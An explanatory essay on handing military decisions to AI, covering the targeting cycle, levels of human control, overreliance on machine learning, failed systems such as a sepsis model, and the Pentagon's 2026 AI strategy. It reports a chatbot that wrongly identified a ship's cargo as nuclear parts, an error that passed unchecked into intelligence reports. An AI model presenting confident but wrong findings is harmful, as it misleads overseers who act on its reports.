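# Whether military decisions should be handed to AI

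## What does it mean to hand a military decision to an algorithm?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose term for software that produces predictions, recommendations or decisions, usually after learning from data. Armed forces already use it for intelligence gathering, surveillance, targeting, logistics and decision support, as Assaad and Dorsey note in *Designing Lawful Military AI* (2025). An algorithm is a procedure that a computer follows, and delegating a decision to one means letting its output determine the decision, wholly or in part. The delegation may be official, or it may happen in practice, when a person still signs the order but the output has already determined the decision.

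Governments have argued about this for more than a decade, but mostly about autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Dorsey and Bo (2025) observe in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that decision-support systems, which analyse information and recommend options to a person who formally decides, have drawn much less attention. Both are used in the same process, and the example of a single strike shows which parts of it each might take over.

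### One strike, step by step

Armed forces plan and carry out attacks through a process they call the targeting cycle. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses several published doctrines into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and choosing the means of attack, executing the mission, and assessing the result. The attack happens in the third phase, but the decision to use force may have begun in the first or second.

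Planning an attack in advance can take days, but a target that turns up unexpectedly may leave only minutes to plan. For unexpected targets, the 2021 edition of the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* sets out six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The Air Force has since revised the publication and added requirements on civilian harm, according to its *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026).

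Suppose a drone is circling over a valley where intelligence officers expect the enemy to hide mobile missile launchers. To *find* is to detect something that fits the commander's priorities, here a long vehicle under some trees. Analysts can watch the video, or image-recognition software can scan it and mark vehicles, which was the American Maven programme's first task. To *fix* is to confirm what the vehicle is and exactly where it stands. Air Force doctrine separates three levels of identification: whether it is friendly, hostile or neutral, what type of platform it is, and, where possible, what it is there to do. Software can compare the vehicle's outline with stored images and combine it with radar or intercepted radio traffic, which presumably helps more with the type than with the intent. To *track* is to keep the vehicle in view, because if the team loses it, they must return to the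 fix step and perhaps to the beginning. Software can follow the vehicle from one sensor to the next.

The step that doctrine calls *target* can be the longest. Staff decide what effect they want and match a weapon to it. They estimate the damage to people and buildings nearby, check the list of places they must not strike, review the rules of engagement (the orders that state when a force may fire) and obtain approval. Software can suggest the weapon or help estimate the damage. Blanchard and Bruun mention an American start-up that advertised a chatbot for choosing the munition. To *engage* is to confirm that the target is hostile and pass the order to the weapon's operator. An autonomous weapon doesn't need an order for the specific target. To *assess* is to look at the site again, and software that compares images from before and after the strike may contribute to a recommendation to strike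 again.

The law of war governs these decisions, and three of its rules recur throughout the debate. Distinction permits attacks only on combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military advantage the attacker expects. Precaution requires the attacker to take feasible steps to verify the target and spare civilians. In the valley, distinction depends on what the vehicle is, and proportionality depends largely on who lives beside it.

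Military commanders already delegate decisions. Under Air Force doctrine, a joint commander can delegate the authority to engage to the air commander, who can delegate it to the head of the operations floor. The doctrine advises giving this authority to whichever post has the best picture of events. Each recipient is a person who can understand the commander's purpose and be held accountable for the result.

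### Data, prediction, judgement, action

Each step in the valley combines data, prediction, judgement and action. The *data* are the recorded observations, such as video, radar returns and radio intercepts. A *prediction* is an estimate of something unknown drawn from those data, such as the probability that the vehicle is a missile launcher. It can be about the present as well as the future. *Judgement* means deciding what matters, how bad each kind of error would be, and what to do given the prediction. The *action* is firing, holding fire, or sending the drone lower for another look.

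A small calculation shows why the second and third of these come apart. Let *p* be the probability that the vehicle is a launcher, *L* the harm of letting a real launcher escape, and *C* the harm of destroying a civilian truck and its driver. Firing carries an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *C*, and holding fire an expected harm of *p* × *L*, so firing comes out better only when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

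Suppose the software puts *p*, the probability that the target is legitimate, at 0.9. An officer who considers a wrongful strike four times as bad as letting a legitimate target escape needs a probability above 0.8 and fires, while one who considers it twenty times as bad needs more than about 0.95 and holds fire. Both have the same data and the same prediction. The formula leaves out a good deal, including the option of waiting, and it is not the legal test, but it correctly shows that the officers disagree about how to weigh the two errors, which better cameras would not resolve.

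In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) argue that humans must still exercise judgement because some uncertainty will remain however much data is collected. Tossing a coin many times establishes that it lands heads half the time, but not how it will land next. Predicting where an enemy will move is partly the same kind of problem. But this uncertainty alone does not show that humans should decide, since a human officer faces it too and may handle it worse. The argument directly supports only the narrower conclusion that even a good estimate of probability does not determine what to do.

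Human judgement still shapes a decision when software takes over. If a developer programs the system to show only vehicles that score above 0.8, the developer has made part of the officer's decision months earlier, without knowing what stands beside the road. Blanchard and Bruun point out that autonomous weapons and decision-support systems can both move targeting decisions into design and development, where someone decides in general terms what types of target the system will look for. Much of what people call a machine's decision is software applying that general choice to a case its developers never saw.

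### Four kinds of system

The oldest kind of military algorithm follows hand-written rules. A programmer writes, for example, that the system should mark an aircraft as hostile if it flies above a certain speed and gives no friendly identification signal. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), military decision-support systems of this kind go back to the 1970s and relied on intricate decision trees. An engineer can trace an output to the rule that produced it, but the rules cover only the situations their author foresaw.

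A trained classifier sorts inputs into categories such as "launcher" and "truck", but its developers never write down what a launcher looks like. Instead, they run thousands of images labelled by people through a program with a very large number of adjustable values. The program produces a guess for each image, and a training procedure compares the guess with the label and adjusts every value slightly to reduce the error. After many passes the guesses fit the labels, and the developers test the model on images that they held back. This procedure does not ensure that the model learns the features that define a launcher. If most of the launcher photographs come from desert exercises, the model may rely on the sand instead of the vehicle's shape, and the test will not expose the flaw if the held-back images also contain sand. The same model may misclassify vehicles in a forest and still give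 its answers high confidence scores.

Probasco and colleagues illustrate the problem with overhead pictures of Houston, Russia and Germany. A model that has learned to pick out flooded buildings in Houston would not necessarily be able to do so in the other two places. They also note that models for forecasting shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. The second example is stronger evidence because those failures happened, whereas the pictures only show why one should expect them. War makes the problem worse because enemies hide their most valuable equipment, which is often rare to begin with, so there are few examples to learn from. Some enemies also use deception.

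It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a weapon's software has had enough training. The South Korean firm Hanwha Aerospace makes an anti-tank missile, the Cheongeom, whose software reportedly learned from more than 800,000 frames of target images. Wood and colleagues calculate that this amounts to between 3.7 and 9.25 hours of footage at ordinary film or computer-video speeds, and they doubt that it is enough for a weapon meant to destroy vehicles with people inside. The conversion is a little unfair, because the published figure could refer to varied stills, which would make a substantial training set, or to successive frames from a few test drives, which would make a poor one.

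Language models are another kind of trained model. Developers train them on enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next. The models can then answer questions, summarise reports, draft plans and, when connected to other software, carry out tasks. This breadth worries Probasco and colleagues. Engineers can test a tool that does one job, such as calculating which ground a sniper can see from a given point. But some companies have demonstrated language-model products that identify enemy units, look up facts, propose courses of action and send commands to a drone, all through one chat window. Users of such a product have little to show them which of these uses have been tested.

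The term "autonomous weapon" describes what a weapon does, and almost any technique can be used to build one, including rules, classifiers and language models. Blanchard and Bruun note that some classifications even include landmines, while a remotely piloted drone need not be autonomous. In November 2026, when governments meeting in Geneva extended their talks on autonomous weapons into 2027 and 2028, the Turkish outlet A News explained that the person who operates one may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where.

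### Degrees of delegation

There are many arrangements between a person doing everything and a weapon acting alone. In the valley, software might only sort the video, picking forty clips out of nine hours for an analyst to watch. Even that decides something, because nobody will see a launcher that appears only in the footage it left out. The software might go further and recommend, listing the vehicle as a probable launcher and proposing a weapon. It might prepare the strike and carry it out unless an officer objects within a set time. Or it might search the valley and fire by itself.

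Military writers classify these arrangements by the human's place in the "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. A person is *in the loop* when the system cannot strike until that person approves. A person is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself but that person supervises it and can stop it. People are *out of the loop* when the system selects and attacks targets and nobody can step in.

One machine can work at several of these levels. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator engages the target the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that configuration, rules of engagement and command can determine a system's function, whatever its built-in properties. The level can also change in flight. Wood and colleagues describe a module from the Ukrainian manufacturer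 TAF Drones that guides a drone over the last stretch if jamming cuts its link to the operator.

The level of delegation also affects how an error leads to a death. Blanchard and Bruun write that an autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack unless something prevents it. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, harm follows only if a person believes the output and acts on it. That person is therefore a safeguard, but only to the extent that they have the time and means to check the output. Terms such as "in the loop" describe who is able to intervene, but not whether they will. An officer with twenty seconds and only a score on the screen is formally in the loop but adds little to the decision. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, weakens this safeguard further.

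### The case for naming the system

"Military AI" covers so many kinds of software in so many roles that a single verdict on it may not be useful. Wood and colleagues go further and want to keep the term "AI" out of the debate as far as possible. They argue that the term covers a whole class of technologies, while the risks of any one system come from its design, its limitations and the job it does. An objection that succeeds against one system may therefore not apply to another, and rules written for "AI" in general risk being unworkable.

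Most of the paper is a survey of examples meant to support this. The company Clearview AI has offered Ukraine its face-recognition software, whose obvious dangers are false matches and bias between groups. Software from the firm Primer translates and summarises intercepted speech, but it may misread local idiom and flag a harmless expression as suspect. Programs that predict when aircraft need maintenance may learn from unrepresentative data, because the data from an aircraft lost in a catastrophic failure are often lost too. GAMECHANGER, a tool the US Department of Defense uses to search its own policies, does a narrow job and, according to the paper, raises few concerns. Software that nominates people or buildings for attack raises many more. It may be no less accurate than a program that summarises intelligence, but its mistakes can lead much more directly to a strike, and it lets people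 offload the choice of who might die.

This argument limits what both critics and advocates can claim. Evidence that chatbots invent facts shows very little about the image classifier in a missile, and cheaper maintenance does not support the case for automated target lists. General claims hold only where the systems share a weakness, as some do. Blanchard and Bruun list opacity, dependence on good data and failure outside the intended setting as common to AI in decision support and AI in weapons, and Wood and colleagues allow for some overlap of this kind. A general criticism of trained models is therefore a reason to examine a particular model, but it does not show that the model is flawed.

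The question has to specify the task and the degree of delegation as well as the system. Wood and colleagues set aside the circumstances of use to save space, while granting that these usually matter more than the system itself to whether a use is permissible. The two modes of the Patriot show how much this leaves out. A product name can also cover several functions. Probasco and colleagues found that commercial tools mix awareness, planning and prediction, so one screen may combine a map of known positions with a forecast of the enemy's next move and a proposed attack, which do not deserve equal trust. Even for a single image classifier, whether it should mark vehicles in the valley for an analyst who has time to look is a different question from whether it should fire on them once the radio link fails.

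## Why is machine learning so often the first answer proposed?

People who propose military AI often start with the software and then look for places to use it. Critics described this habit decades before anyone trained a classifier on pictures of missile launchers. It makes more sense to start with the task, by asking what has to be decided, how people decide it now, and where they go wrong.

### The law of the instrument

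In *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964), the philosopher Abraham Kaplan complained that researchers tended to frame problems so that the techniques they already knew would solve them. He called this habit the law of the instrument and illustrated it with a small boy who, given a hammer, discovers that everything around him needs pounding. Two years later, the psychologist Abraham Maslow wrote the better-known version, in which everything looks like a nail. In 1976, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued that computers ought not to do certain tasks even if they can.

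In *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013), the writer Evgeny Morozov popularised the word *solutionism* for the habit of treating a problem as technical and solvable by a favoured digital tool before asking whether it is that kind of problem. One of his examples was a kitchen bin with a camera that posted pictures of a household's rubbish online to shame people into recycling.

In *When the Implication Is Not to Design (Technology)* (2011), the design researchers Baumer and Silberman turned the complaint into three questions that a project team can answer: whether a low-tech or non-technical approach would work equally well, whether the technology would cause more trouble than the situation it is supposed to fix, and whether it solves the problem itself or only a version that a computer can handle. The blog post *when not to design* (2024) recommends these questions for much of what is now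 called AI.

The difference between a question and its computable version matters a great deal to armed forces. An officer wants to know whether destroying a vehicle will reduce the missile attacks on a city. A classifier can estimate how closely the vehicle resembles other launchers. This is useful, but a project that reports only classification accuracy could meet every performance goal while the attacks continue.

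Kaplan's law applies to any tool, so it doesn't explain why machine learning in particular is proposed so often. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) offers part of an explanation. The paper is about attempts to build fair algorithms, such as the risk scores that some American judges see before deciding whether to release a defendant. It observes that programmers learn to value code that works anywhere. In machine learning, an engineer describes a problem by the type of learning task, such as sorting inputs into two classes. The same algorithm then seems to suit predicting loan defaults, reoffending and bad hires, because the description leaves out whatever makes these problems different. The description also fits deciding whether a vehicle under some trees is a target, and almost any other yes-or-no question for which somebody has kept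 records.

Selbst and colleagues call one of the resulting errors the solutionism trap, which is the failure to recognise that the best solution may not involve technology. A careful team can keep widening its model to include more of the surrounding institutions, but because it began with the technology, it has no occasion to ask whether to build anything. They describe two situations in which more modelling will not help. In one, people disagree politically about what the goal means, so writing a definition into code takes a side. In the other, a good model would need more information or computing than anyone can obtain, as in their example of predicting how politics will change. An army that wants software to identify which villages support the government could face both difficulties.

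They also claim that when information is limited, approximations are as likely to make things worse as better. They give no evidence for those odds, and a rough model can still beat a tired analyst's guess. Their advice to study what might happen before installing a system where the stakes are high is easier to accept.

People may propose machine learning because it is the tool they know, but it is sometimes the right tool. A headquarters that has always relied on staff officers may have a similar bias and see every problem as a shortage of them. Knowing why a proposal came so early is a good reason to ask about the alternatives, but the proposal may still be right, so someone has to measure whether the system works.

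### Assuming that it works

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that people often skip that measurement. According to the paper, companies, policymakers and even critics tend to assume that a system does what its seller claims, and then debate whether it is fair, explainable or open to abuse. If it does not work, there may be no benefit to weigh against the harm. The paper borrows the historian Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype" for criticism that exaggerates a technology's powers in order to warn about them. People debating military AI can make the same assumption when they ask whether an accurate machine should be allowed to kill, because the question presupposes that the machine is accurate.

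"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" draws on a public database of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies, and examines 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself failed. It sorts the failures into four groups: tasks that no system could do, such as reading criminality from a face; engineering mistakes; breakdowns after deployment; and false or misleading claims about what a product can do. One case concerned English tests that foreign students took for British visas. After journalists uncovered cheating, the testing company ran voice-recognition software over the recordings. The software classed 58 per cent of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39 per cent as questionable. The Home Office, which lacked the expertise to check these results, began cancelling visas. Experts later gave estimates of the error rate ranging from 1 to 30 per cent.

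A collection of failures can't show how often AI fails, because it leaves out the successes. The paper also predates most of today's language models, and its remarks about what such models cannot do are now outdated. Its central question has held up better, and the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reprinted the paper's taxonomy of failures.

A hospital product shows what it takes to answer the question. Sepsis, a runaway reaction to infection, can kill within days, and early antibiotics help, so even a few hours' warning would be valuable. Epic, an American maker of electronic health records, sold a model that recalculated each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals were using it, as Raji and colleagues note, when Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation in 2021,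 meaning that people other than the developer tested the model on patients whose data had not been used to build it.

Epic had reported an "area under the curve" of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Wong and his colleagues measured 0.63. Their data covered 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis. At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model flagged 6,971 stays, and 843 of these involved sepsis:

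843 / 6,971 ≈ 12 per cent of alerts were correct;

843 / 2,552 ≈ 33 per cent of sepsis cases triggered an alert.

Doctors who answered every alert would therefore have found sepsis about one time in eight and had no warning of the other 1,709 cases. Hospitals pay for the model to flag patients with sepsis who have not received antibiotics promptly, and it did so in only 183 cases.

Epic objected that the study left out the tuning hospitals should do before switching the model on, and it later overhauled the product. The study's one hospital system may also be unrepresentative. But the gap between 0.63 and the advertised range was large, and it became public only after the model was in wide use. Hospitals can at least find such a gap, because doctors usually learn within days whether a patient had sepsis. A military may never learn whether its model was right about the vehicle in the valley,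 because nobody may ever inspect the wreck.

A military case from 2026 had no such numbers, and nobody checked the output until very late. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, which relays a CNN investigation, an analyst at a special operations command in Hawaii used a chatbot during the war with Iran to examine intelligence about a Chinese ship. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly identified the ship's cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard intelligence report format, and officials treated it as ordinary intelligence. Aircraft were in the air and an armed team was preparing to board when officials looked more closely and called off the operation.

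This account rests on unnamed sources, and CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government tool, but it suggests how the assumption spreads through an organisation. The officers who received the report had no reason to ask whether the software worked, because nothing in the report's format suggested that software was involved. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who runs a wargaming programme at Stanford, said that bad intelligence officers have always hidden their uncertainty, and that AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the data came from (Keating, 2026, *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*).

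### Grading the hamlets

Long before machine learning, armed forces were mistaking a computable version of a problem for the problem itself. The American war in Vietnam depended partly on who controlled the countryside, which nobody could observe directly. In 1967 the United States introduced the Hamlet Evaluation System, in which American district advisers graded thousands of hamlets every month on 18 indicators, half about security and half about development. A computer in Saigon combined the grades into one letter for each hamlet, from A for the most secure to E, with V for those under communist control. Staff then counted everyone in the A, B and C hamlets as living in relative security and reported their share of the population.

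By the start of 1968 the share was about 67 per cent, and officials were citing such figures as evidence that they were winning. At the end of January, communist forces attacked more than a hundred towns and cities in the Tet offensive.

The offensive showed that officials had misused the figure, but not necessarily that the figure was wrong, since the system graded rural hamlets and the attackers went mainly for the towns. Officials had wanted to know whether the enemy was losing the capacity and will to fight, and had accepted a rating of hamlets as the answer. The percentage was also less reliable than it looked, because advisers could not safely visit every hamlet, they depended on local officials and interpreters, and many felt pressure to show progress. The data were still useful to the political scientists Stathis Kalyvas and Matthew Kocher, who used them decades later to study patterns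 of violence in the war.

Selbst and colleagues describe a similar shift in American courts. A judge may sentence someone in order to punish, deter, rehabilitate or incapacitate, among other purposes. A risk score measures only how likely the person is to offend again, which draws attention to incapacitation, so a court that uses one may come to favour that purpose without anyone having decided that it should.

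The Hamlet Evaluation System involved no machine learning. The computer only did arithmetic on assessments that people supplied. A trained model could make it harder to notice that a recorded measure has replaced what commanders want to know, because its developers have to choose something recorded for it to predict. A model trained on the hamlet grades would have learned to predict what advisers wrote on their forms, and could have done so very accurately while giving commanders no new information about the war.

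### What the Pentagon ordered in 2026

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, signed a memo setting out an AI Acceleration Strategy for the Pentagon, which the Trump administration had renamed the Department of War. In it, the Department of War (2026) aims to become an "AI-first" fighting force, and most of the memo consists of orders with deadlines.

Each of the seven lead projects has one responsible leader, who reports progress every month. Users must be able to demonstrate first results within six months. Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies to try out new ways of fighting. Agent Network develops AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, for managing battles "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". GenAI.mil gives the department's three million military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models. Every military department,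 combatant command and agency also had 30 days to name at least three projects of its own.

The memo also calls for the department to have the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement not set by statute, and the memo lists testing and certification among the places where "blockers" occur. Hegseth writes that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend. Within 180 days, contracts for AI services were to include terms permitting any lawful use.

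The 30-day target is hard to reconcile with testing. If a unit spends March learning where a planning tool fails, and a new model replaces the old one in April, some of what the unit learned may no longer hold. Newer models may well be better on average, but an officer who relies on one needs to know which mistakes it makes.

One order comes close to making the law of the instrument official policy. Exercises and experiments that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI and autonomous capabilities face a funding review, so a commander who sees no use for AI in an exercise has a financial reason to find one. Units must also redesign their procedures as if current AI had existed when those procedures began. This could expose a good deal of pointless paperwork, but it assumes that nothing simpler than AI would do, which is the question Baumer and Silberman raise.

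The official defence is that the department used too little AI in the past. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* reports that Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, has said this. If he is right, a strong push may be needed to overcome inertia, and some of the resulting projects will replace worse procedures. Annett and Giordano themselves think that plans to put commercial language models on the department's networks amount to changing who makes decisions.

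Hegseth followed the strategy by announcing an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. Under a four-star officer, it would build and supply autonomous and robotic systems for all the services. The United States has 11 combatant commands and last added one in 2019, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

The command does not exist yet. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that Hegseth's memo set up Project Agincourt to prepare for it by 1 October 2027. The president can create the command under existing law, but the Senate would have to confirm its head, and Congress may have to legislate before the command can have the budget and buying powers Hegseth described. A small Pentagon office already advises on how the services should spend money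 on autonomy. A day after the announcement, the Army issued its own instructions, including faster fielding of autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and reconnaissance systems by the 2028 fiscal year.

### Overload, rivalry, sales, money and staff

Several pressures lead officials to propose machine learning first, and some are better reasons to delegate decisions than others. Information overload is the most defensible because it starts with a task that needs doing. Drones and satellites record more than analysts can watch, which is why the Pentagon started Maven in 2017. But a shortage of analysts is mainly a reason to use software that sorts the recordings. It is a much weaker reason to use software that recommends whom to attack, and a system that produces more leads than officers can check just shifts the overload to them.

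Rivalry with other powers also leads people to propose AI. In his memo, Hegseth calls military AI a race and concludes that speed wins. Whether competition justifies delegating decisions depends on what speed achieves in battle, but fear of falling behind can lead people to propose it even where speed achieves little. That fear also encourages loose reasoning from other countries' wars. Reuters, explaining the new command, cites an estimate that drones cause about 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine. This is strong evidence for using cheap drones but weak evidence for letting them make the decisions, because they can be deadly with a person steering them. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, said late in 2026 that the technology for drones to operate with little or no human intervention still falls short of its promise, according to Defense Daily's *Former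 Ukrainian Adviser Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy*.

Vendors have an interest in describing a customer's problem as one their product solves, and they usually know the product better than the customer does. Raji and colleagues recount how Amazon marketed its face-recognition service to American police. When the American Civil Liberties Union ran the software on members of Congress at its default settings, it falsely matched 28 of them with police mugshots. Amazon replied that police should require a confidence of 95 or 99 per cent, but its own promotional material had used 80 or 85 per cent, and at least one police customer said it did not know it had to change the setting. An army buying target-recognition software could be misled in the same way, although it has more engineers than a police department.

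Budgets create a demand for projects to spend them on. The Pentagon requested about $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in the 2027 fiscal year, up from roughly $226 million, according to the law blog Inside Government Contracts. An office whose budget grows more than two hundredfold will probably find uses for autonomy quickly. But Congress may not grant the request. The start-up money for the new command depends on a special budget bill, and Myers (2026) described its passage as doubtful in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported that by late November, Republican lawmakers thought the $350 billion defence bill was close to failing.

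The effect of staff cuts is harder to assess. Early in 2025 the Pentagon announced that it would shrink its civilian workforce by 5 to 8 per cent, and managers with fewer people to do the same work will naturally consider software. That is a plausible motive, but it doesn't show that the software can replace the departed staff. In May 2025 Hegseth also ordered the department's independent office for operational testing, which checks whether systems work, to cut its staff by about half.

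### Do failed trials stop?

Advocates of rapid adoption can answer much of this criticism by pointing out that nobody knows in advance where a new tool will work. Researchers found the flaws in the sepsis model by examining the results after hospitals used it. Committees that study every application beforehand would miss good uses as well as bad ones, and soldiers sometimes find uses that no planner thought of. Hegseth's memo makes this case, calling for continuous field experiments, feedback within days, and small teams whose failures speed up learning.

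This is a persuasive argument for trying things in an office or on a training range. It is weaker in combat, where a failed trial harms people other than those running it. In both settings, the argument holds only if someone stops the trials that fail, since people who keep everything they try have learned very little from trying it.

Some civilian organisations have abandoned AI systems after poor results, and others have kept them. The MD Anderson cancer centre in Texas dropped IBM's Watson after spending $62 million without results. New York's transport authority went ahead with face recognition after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100 per cent. Indiana's governor persisted with automated welfare decisions after denials rose by 54 per cent, partly, according to Raji and colleagues, because of the $1.4 billion contract behind the system. Because they chose these cases to illustrate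 failure, the cases can't show how often organisations persist, only that a bad result sometimes doesn't stop them, especially after a leader has committed money and reputation.

The leaders of the Pentagon's Project Agincourt promised in October 2026 to use competitions, exercises and combat to decide which systems grow and "which are cut", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, but they gave no date for the start of operational tests. The department already runs one contest roughly like this, offering up to $100 million for software that lets one operator direct a mixed fleet of unmanned vehicles. ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that companies that fail a round are eliminated, that evaluators use live tests and consider whether each entry reduces the operator's workload, and that the department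 plans to publish the results.

Eliminating companies is a real check on vendors, but it doesn't test whether the unit needs the software at all. A contest of this kind finds the best entry, which may still be worse than what the unit did before. To find out, the evaluators would have to run the same mission with a unit that uses a simpler tool or no software, and be prepared to accept that this unit did better. The January strategy makes such a comparison less likely by threatening the funding of exercises that leave AI out.

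Hegseth ordered metrics of "usage and mission impact", which are to be the main basis for deciding what to fund and what to abandon. Usage is easy to count, and it will rise in any organisation whose head has ordered people to use the tool. The department needs to know mission impact, but the memo does not define it. If officials rely on usage instead, log-in counts could come to serve as the hamlet grades did. Congress has shown some concern about measurement. Field (2026) observes in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that the House and Senate drafts of the annual defence bill both encouraged the Pentagon to set metrics for success. The Senate committee's version of an autonomous command would have authority over operational testing.

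A programme can survive a serious failure, and sometimes it should. On the first day of the Iran war, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Keating reports that the likely cause was outdated data in the targeting system, a descendant of Maven, and that its manufacturer, Palantir, responded with upgrades meant to make the system recheck its intelligence before recommending a target. If stale data was the whole problem, that may be a sensible repair. But it would not address the pace of the campaign, which struck 1,000 targets that day and left people little time to notice an outdated database entry.

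## Which features of a decision make it fit or unfit for an algorithm?

Palantir's upgrade should help when a strike depends on a recorded fact, such as whether a building now houses a school. Other military decisions depend on unrecorded facts, or on a choice between aims that no record could settle. The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay based an influential account of military AI on this difference.

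### Cheap prediction and what it needs

*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) starts from the idea in the economics of technology that when something becomes cheaper, whatever people use with it tends to become more valuable. Their earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020), gives the example of cheaper bread expanding the market for butter. They treat machine learning as a cheap way to make predictions, and they count filling in any missing information as prediction, including translating a text or recognising an object in a photograph. A decision also takes data, judgement and action, so cheaper predictions should make good data and clear judgement more valuable.

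*Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, a shorter account by Goldfarb and Lindsay in The National Interest, names Amazon, Uber and FedEx among the firms that gained from AI because they had invested in data and chosen carefully what to predict. An army in combat has patchier data, some of which the enemy may have tampered with, and its government may disagree about what the fighting is for. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect an army that relies more on AI to depend more on its people, who must decide what to predict, notice when the data no longer apply, and work out what to do with the answer. They think much of this work will fall to junior officers.

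People can leave a decision to an algorithm if they can state their judgement in advance. Georgia Tech, where Lindsay teaches, presents the mining company Rio Tinto's self-driving trucks as a favourable case in its summary of the 2022 article. The trucks have good maps and predictable traffic, and someone has to intervene only when a road closes or an obstacle appears. In medicine, some diagnoses lead straight to one treatment, which a developer could write into the software. But treatment for diabetes or depression varies a lot between patients, and a doctor has to judge each case.

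The economic argument only partly supports Goldfarb and Lindsay's conclusion. An army may not supply more judgement even when judgement becomes more valuable. The pace of the campaign that hit the school in Minab made careful judgement more valuable and left officers less time for it. An army can also make a judgement once, in a software setting, and apply it to every target. Goldfarb and Lindsay acknowledge this and expect it to concentrate decisions at the top.

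### Sorting tasks by data and judgement

The 2020 essay classifies tasks by whether good data are plentiful and whether people can define what they want.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Defined judgement | Automation has the advantage: logistics and administration | Automation is risky: targeting error |
| Difficult judgement | Humans and machines work together: intelligence and planning | Humans have the advantage: strategy and command |

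Ordering spare parts suits an algorithm because the army has years of records and a clear goal, which is for the parts to arrive on time. When an autonomous weapon searches for targets, someone has defined what it should attack, but poor data may lead it to fire on civilians or its own side. Intelligence analysts have plenty of recordings, but what counts as important changes with the mission. A commander deciding whether to widen a war has few comparable cases to learn from and no agreed measure of success.

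Tasks can move between these cells. Aircraft maintenance belongs nearer the sparse column than ordinary logistics does, because crashes often destroy the data. Tasks can also move the other way. Reuters reported in December 2024 that a Ukrainian system had collected two million hours of drone video since 2022, so Ukraine's data on what Russian vehicles look like is probably not sparse.

A clear rule can make a judgement seem better defined than it is. For example, an army could declare every vehicle that moves in a valley after dark hostile. A machine could apply that rule, but telling a launcher crew from a farmer would be just as hard as before.

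### Why stable institutions matter

Lindsay later gave a deeper reason for the shortage of data and clear judgement. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), he argues that automation depends on institutions, meaning the rules, standards and shared expectations that let people cooperate. A delivery firm's software works partly because streets have official names, customers want their parcels, and courts enforce contracts. War tends to break out where these institutions are weak. He concludes that the conditions that help AI perform well also make conventional war less likely.

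Lindsay tests war against eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell proposed for tasks suited to machine learning. These include well-defined inputs and outputs, a relationship between them that does not change quickly, large sets of examples, and clear feedback. He thinks nearly all of the conditions are hard to meet in war. The exception is tolerance for error, because commanders accept that some bombs miss, though they accept much less error in a hostage rescue or anything involving nuclear weapons. The need for a stable relationship also undermines a common argument for military AI, which is that it will speed up war. If it does, circumstances will change faster and the models will go out of date sooner.

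Lindsay's historical case is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan of the 1980s for an automated shield against ballistic missiles. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising on its software. He argued that programmers would have to make assumptions about enemy missiles and decoys, both of which the enemy could change on the day of battle. No test could reproduce the real attack. Military software usually becomes reliable because engineers repair it in the field, but a war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave them no time to do so.

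Militaries can still automate some decisions, since armies contain institutions of their own. Lindsay expects the best results where procedures are most bureaucratic, as in supply, personnel, medicine and some intelligence analysis. Even there, good software can't make up for a bad plan. Goldfarb and Lindsay point out that efficient resupply would not have compensated for Russia's failure to prepare for determined Ukrainian resistance in 2022.

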